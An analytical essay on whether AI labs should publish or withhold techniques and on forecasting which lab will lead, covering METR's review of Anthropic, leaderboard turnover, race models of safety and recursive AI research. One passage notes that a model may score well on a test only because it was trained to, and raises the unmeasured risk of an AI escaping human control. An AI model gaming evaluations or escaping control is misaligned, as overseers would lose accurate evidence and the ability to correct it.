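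A committee of the British House of Commons has already asked for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and pointing out that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

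Byrne's argument seems right within its scope, since the committee doesn't train AI models. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but METR's staff have already read the material. Anthropic's stated reason is to keep the evidence from competitors, which may slow a dangerous race, as Bostrom's argument implies, and certainly protects its business. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each effect influenced the decision.

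Access to private data can change an evaluator's verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR had seen the unpublished version of the report and much other data, and it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

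Anthropic generally handles the conflict between secrecy and accountability by letting trusted evaluators see what it won't publish and report their conclusions. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a finding that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable say over such reports because of trade secrets.

Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this is enough. An accountant can certify a company's books because everyone knows what the numbers should mean. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control, and a model may do well on a test only because it was trained to. Evaluators therefore rely largely on judgement. Other experts can't challenge that judgement, or turn it into a standard for the whole industry, unless they see the evidence.

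### One decision from two sides

Suppose a laboratory invents a technique that triples training efficiency and has no obvious criminal use. The laboratory and the public would need different information to decide whether the laboratory should publish it.

| Subject | What the laboratory needs to know | What the public needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Whether they already have the technique, and how soon they would find it | How many developers would move close to the front |
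| The lead | How much income it brings | Whether the laboratory would use it to be more careful |
| Benefits of publishing | Easier hiring and improvements by outsiders | Cheaper and better AI from every developer |
| Oversight | Whether an evaluator's report would give the technique away | Whether anyone independent has seen the evidence |

In an invented example, rivals would take a year to discover a laboratory's technique themselves, and four months to put it to use once they knew it. The laboratory therefore gets four months of exclusive use if it publishes at once, ten if it publishes after six months, and 16 if it keeps the technique secret. Each extra month of exclusive use is worth $20 million. Publishing at once also brings $100 million in better hiring and outside improvements, while publishing after six months brings $80 million because the technique is less new by then. If rivals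 already have the technique, the extra months are worth nothing.

| Chance that rivals already have it | Never publish | Publish after six months | Publish at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $240 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $120 million | $140 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $24 million | $92 million | $100 million |

An embargo like DeepMind's is the best option when a laboratory is unsure what its rivals know, as is often the case. OpenAI reportedly assumed, wrongly, that other companies already knew about the training behind o1.

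The public's gains and losses from publication differ from the laboratory's. Much of the laboratory's $20 million a month would come from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, so that part isn't a gain to society as a whole. Publishing at once would let every developer train models with a third of the compute, up to a year earlier. If these were the only effects, the public would prefer immediate publication in every row of the table, while the laboratory would choose it only in the last.

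At recent rates of progress, a technique that gives a threefold improvement puts a laboratory roughly three and a half months ahead of its rivals, and publication would soon remove that lead. Someone who shares Bostrom's worry might prefer the laboratory to keep the technique secret, but only if it would use the time for testing or a pause. The laboratory knows its own plans best but has an interest in sounding careful, so the public would need a commitment that an evaluator could check. The evaluator might have to see the secret technique to do so.

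The public can also have a stronger reason than the inventors or their laboratory to keep a technique secret. If a technique made it easy to remove a model's safeguards, its inventors might still want to publish it for the credit, and the laboratory might lose little by letting them.

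## How should a forecaster use this record to predict who will lead?

The value of publishing or withholding a technique depends partly on who is likely to lead afterwards. The five cases suggest that originators usually don't lead, at least when they are organisations. But five cases leave the odds very uncertain, and the company with the best AI model now changes every few months. A reasonable forecast is that a large company that publishes an important technique in 2027 has about a one in four chance of having the best model a year later.

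### Scoring the five cases

The table scores each originating organisation on the four yardsticks. "Disputed" means that the answer depends on what one counts.

| Technique and originator | First to deploy | Most users | Most revenue | Best test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (universities) | No: AT&T read cheques | No: no product | No: no product | No: AT&T led in 1995 |
| Transformer (Google) | Yes: in search, 2019 | Disputed: search or chatbots? | Disputed: accounts don't separate it | Disputed: led only at times |
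| GANs (Montreal) | No: companies did | No: no product | No: no product | No: Nvidia and DeepMind led |
| Diffusion models (Stanford, Berkeley) | No: OpenAI and start-ups | No: no product | No: no product | No: OpenAI led by 2021 |
| RLHF (OpenAI, with DeepMind) | Yes: InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes: ChatGPT | Disputed: Anthropic caught up | Disputed: first place keeps changing |

The table has three yeses, five disputed cells and twelve noes. All twelve noes are for universities, so the table is better evidence that universities lack products than that companies lose their lead by publishing.

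If success means at least two yeses, RLHF is the only success among the five cases, assuming OpenAI gets the credit for it. Resolving the disputes over the transformer in Google's favour would add a second. If DeepMind gets the credit for RLHF instead, and the transformer disputes remain unresolved, there are no successes.

Inventors did much better as individuals. One fair test is whether any of a technique's inventors worked for an organisation while it led in using the technique. Three of the five techniques pass. Backpropagation passes because Yann LeCun was at AT&T and Geoffrey Hinton later joined Google, the transformer because Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI before ChatGPT, and RLHF because Jan Leike was at OpenAI. Diffusion is disputed because two of its inventors were at Google when it built a very good image generator but didn't release it. GANs fail because none of Ian Goodfellow's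 employers overtook Nvidia. All five techniques pass a looser test of whether any inventor prospered.

The results for individuals look better partly because a technique counts as a success if just one of its inventors got lucky. The transformer had eight authors, so it had eight chances to succeed. Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos had good claims to inventing backpropagation but earned little from it.

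### From five cases to a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. One success in five suggests 20 per cent, but with so few cases the next one could easily change that figure. Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century, allows for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

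(successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (1 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 2/7, or about 29%.

The rule follows from treating every success rate as equally likely before seeing any cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of exactly one success in five is 5p(1 − p)⁴. Weighting each rate by that chance gives an average rate of 2/7, with the middle 90 per cent of the weight between about 6 and 58 per cent.

| How one scores the cases | Successes | Laplace's rule | 90% interval |
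|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations, crediting DeepMind for RLHF | 0 of 5 | 14% | 1–39% |
| Organisations, crediting OpenAI for RLHF | 1 of 5 | 29% | 6–58% |
| The same, with the transformer as a success | 2 of 5 | 43% | 15–73% |
| Inventors who worked for a leader | 3 of 5 | 57% | 27–85% |
| Inventors who prospered | 5 of 5 | 86% | 61–99% |

Even with an interval as wide as 6 to 58 per cent, on these assumptions there is only about an 11 per cent chance that originating organisations succeed more than half the time, so a forecaster needs a special reason to expect them to win routinely. But a forecaster can't tell from these data whether the success rate is one in ten or one in two, or even whether inventing a technique helps. If four equally strong laboratories competed, each would have a 25 per cent chance of leading whether or not it had invented anything, which is very close to the 29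 per cent estimated for originators.

The interval is also too narrow, because the formula assumes the cases are independent. OpenAI and Google appear repeatedly in these histories, and Google's decision to be cautious about releasing AI to the public affected both its chatbots and its image generator.

Studying only famous techniques biases the record, and adding more famous techniques would not fix this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that originators keep their advantage with 50 out of 100 good techniques. Rivals never take up most of those 50, so only five become famous. Rivals do well with the other 50, and 20 of those techniques become famous. A historian who studied the 25 famous techniques would find that originators kept their advantage with five of them, or 20 per cent, when the true rate was 50 per cent.

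The bias can also make originators look more successful than they are. RLHF is on the list in large part because its originator succeeded, and if ChatGPT had flopped, it might be an obscure method for training simulated robots. Overall, the famous cases probably still understate how often originators win, but nobody knows by how much.

### How often first place changes hands

The cases cover decades, but a forecaster usually wants to know about next year, and for that it is more useful to look at which models have recently led the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is a combined score that gives more weight to the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

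Epoch AI has published the date and score of each model that set a record up to 1 September 2026. Grouping those models by company gives the following periods in first place.

| Company | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
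| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | At least 84 |

First place changed companies nine times between January 2024 and September 2026. The tenth change came when OpenAI retook it with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models from the same two companies held the top two places by November. Globaia, using Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes since March 2023, all of which must have come after GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024. Ten to twelve changes in 35 months is roughly one every three months.

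Turnover looks faster when counted by model rather than by company. The Decoder reports 17 changes of top model since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. But a company that replaces its own top model keeps its lead. Even so, Epoch AI found that no model has come close to GPT-4's year at the top, and that the next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

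Some of these changes are too close to call. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive, so its record of who led can change. In July, it scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, which would have left OpenAI in first place that summer. By September, the scores were 161.7 and 162.5, which meant Anthropic had led since June.

The gaps are also small when measured in time. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so Fable 5's 0.8-point lead in the September figures amounts to less than three weeks of progress. Gemini 3 Pro led by 2.8 points in November 2025, or about two and a half months of progress, but Google kept first place for only 23 days. A forecaster can't tell from the size of a lead how long a company will stay ahead, because a rival may have its next model nearly ready.

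Even so, the turnover is far from random. OpenAI held first place on about 75 per cent of the days between January 2024 and September 2026, compared with 21 per cent for Anthropic and 4 per cent for Google. No other company held it. OpenAI invented neither the transformer nor diffusion models, but for most of that time it was a better bet to lead than the inventor of either.

Going by these dates, the company in first place on a given day was also first a year later 58 per cent of the time, counting only days with a full year of data after them. OpenAI was the leader in all of those cases. In the other 42 per cent, one of the other two companies led a year later, so each had about a 21 per cent chance. These percentages are rough because they come from fewer than three years of history.

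Who led, and when, depends on the index. In January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of one another on Artificial Analysis' index (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*). Anthropic took first place there in February with Claude Opus 4.6 (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), while OpenAI still led on Epoch AI's index. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis' index. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*).

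Which company leads also depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Two months later, Astra's successor came first on a new test of professional work in fields such as chip design and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) still called it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. A forecast that a company "will lead" therefore can't be judged true or false unless it specifies the test and the date.

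Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that some businesses avoid long commitments to one company's models so that they can switch as the lead changes. If many do this, a few months in first place will earn a company less than it used to.

### What a short lead does to safety

A forecaster may care who leads because of how carefully the leader will behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of how carefully the winner behaves when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

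A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the team behind would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The team behind gives up only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of at most

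s = Δ / e

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the lead reduces the chance to 60 per cent. A short lead is dangerous in this model because a leader with a close rival can't afford many precautions.

Knowing more about rivals can make disaster more likely. Let μ be 0.6 and e be 1. If neither of two teams knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of μ/(2e) = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If both know all capabilities, the average gap between them is μ/3 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster averages 80 per cent. A team that knows nothing weighs the slightly better chance of winning from cutting safety against the greater risk of disaster. A leader who knows that a rival is close has to cut safety far enough to make overtaking pointless. With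 five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 88 per cent when they know nothing and 90 per cent when they know everything.

Publication could increase the danger by reducing the leader's advantage and helping rivals judge how close they are. Public rankings also reveal who is close, even when companies keep their methods secret.

The percentages depend on severe assumptions, so they are not predictions. They assume that the race has one finish and one winner, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, the companies at the frontier have overtaken one another about ten times, and they face the same rivals again after each release. A company that behaves badly can lose customers or attract regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training after safety incidents in 2026, and neither dropped out of the race.

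Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues let developers repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and copy whoever does best. The results depended heavily on how soon someone could win. When victory is near, developers who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. When it is far off, society may instead benefit from encouraging more risk. Han and colleagues also found that private and public interests conflict only under particular combinations of risk and timing, so a close race doesn't always call for regulation.

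In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another, if each would lose little by being careful when others are not, and if each would gain little by cheating. Rapid turnover in the lead might reduce the gain from cheating, because a company that skips a safety test to come first gains less if it stays first for only a few weeks. This would not hold if one release could settle the race for good, which is the case that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had in mind.

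### Could AI research end the turnover?

Past leads faded because rivals copied the technique or found something as good. Future leads may not fade if a laboratory can use a technique privately to speed up its own research. An efficiency gain gives a head start of fixed length, but faster research would lengthen it every month.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research is METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with the models' improvement on well-specified tasks between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In April, Epoch AI had called such gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected them to matter more within a few years. It pointed out that the companies with the most chips can also run the most AI researchers, so the capability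 gap could widen even if the computing gap stayed the same.

A rough calculation shows how quickly a lead from faster research could grow. Suppose two companies each increase training compute fivefold a year, and better techniques raise efficiency tenfold a year. If one company then doubles the speed of its research on techniques, its efficiency rises a hundredfold in a year instead of tenfold. Its rival is then tenfold behind in effective compute and needs about seven months to make up the difference at its own pace. The lead would be about three and a half months after half a year, and more than a year after two years. Doubling research speed for six months gives about the same lead as a secret technique that triples efficiency, and the lead keeps growing while the company's research stays faster.

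In some scenarios progress keeps accelerating, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition for this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The condition depends on r, the number of times that efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of research the chips can do. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before. If r is ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the amount of research AI can do.

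*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, describes what rapid acceleration might look like. A leading company keeps its best models for its own research. The models make its work on techniques 50% faster in early 2026, and by autumn 2027 they make about a year's worth of progress every week. A secret method would help such a company discover the next one before any rival had found the first.

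There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would compound like this. Testing an idea takes chips, and a company with ten times as many AI researchers doesn't have ten times as many chips for their experiments. The companies also sell the models that speed up research, so a rival's engineers can use them too. A lead grows only if one company accelerates more than the others, which METR's study can't show because it covered only Anthropic. AI-assisted research may even help a company that is behind, and DeepMind's new head credited it for Google's recovery in 2026.

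The rankings don't settle the question either. Epoch AI's trend up to June 2026, extended to early December, gives a record of about 169, while Globaia puts the actual record at 174. That is more than four months ahead of the trend, but within the range of 165 to 175 that Epoch AI expected for a single new model. No company has publicly pulled away from the rest, but one could do so without the rankings showing it if it kept its best model private.

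### A forecast for a technique published in 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 one of the three companies that have held first place publishes a technique that triples training efficiency. The company isn't in first place at the time. Will it have the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index a year later?

The adjustments are easiest to make in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 29 per cent means odds of 2 to 5, or 0.4. The multipliers below are judgements, so readers can replace any they disagree with.

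| Adjustment | Multiply the odds by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start from one success in five | – | 29% |
| Famous cases probably understate success | 1.25 | 33% |
| The originator has products and computers | 1.5 | 43% |
| First place changes often, and this company doesn't hold it | 0.6 | 31% |
| Rivals adopt techniques faster than they used to | 0.8 | 26% |
| The current leader may be speeding up its own research | 0.9 | 24% |

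The adjustment for selection is small because the RLHF case suggests that the bias runs in more than one direction. The adjustment for being a company could be larger. One of the two companies in the five cases succeeded, which gives an estimate of 50 per cent under Laplace's rule, but two cases are too few to justify adjusting fully to that figure.

Based on turnover alone, the figure for a company that isn't in first place would be 21 per cent, so multiplying by 0.6 moves the estimate about halfway there from 43 per cent. The next adjustment reflects how quickly rivals now act. Meta took six years to adopt RLHF, but DeepSeek took only four months to roughly match o1, so little of the head start is likely to be left after a year. The final adjustment is small because rivals may be speeding up too.

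The result is about one in four, though anything from 10 to 45 per cent would be defensible. That is barely above the 21 per cent from turnover alone. The two figures aren't independent, since one was used to calculate the other, but nothing in the record suggests that inventing the technique would add much to the company's chances.

Other details matter more. If the company already held first place, the forecaster would use 58 per cent instead of 21, and faster research would help the company instead of its rivals, so the same steps would give about 47 per cent. If the originator were a university, the answer would be close to zero, because no university has had the top model in this period.

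Keeping the technique secret would, at most, cancel the adjustment for faster adoption and raise the forecast to about 29 per cent. Rethink Priorities estimates that secrecy would have delayed GPT-3's rivals by about six months. Adding four months to put the technique to use gives a head start of about ten months, which would end before the year covered by the forecast. Secrecy would matter more for a forecast six months ahead.

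The forecast depends most on which question the forecaster asks. Google and OpenAI were each the first to put their own technique into a product, so Laplace's rule gives a company a 75 per cent chance of being first to deploy what it invents, with a 90 per cent interval from 37 to 98 per cent. That company may still be unlikely to have the best model a year later.

A forecaster would have reason to abandon the turnover figures if one company held first place for a very long time. No company has held it for more than 216 days since GPT-4 lost it. If one held it for a year while its rivals had similar numbers of chips, private gains from AI research would be a likely explanation, and the current leader would deserve much better odds.
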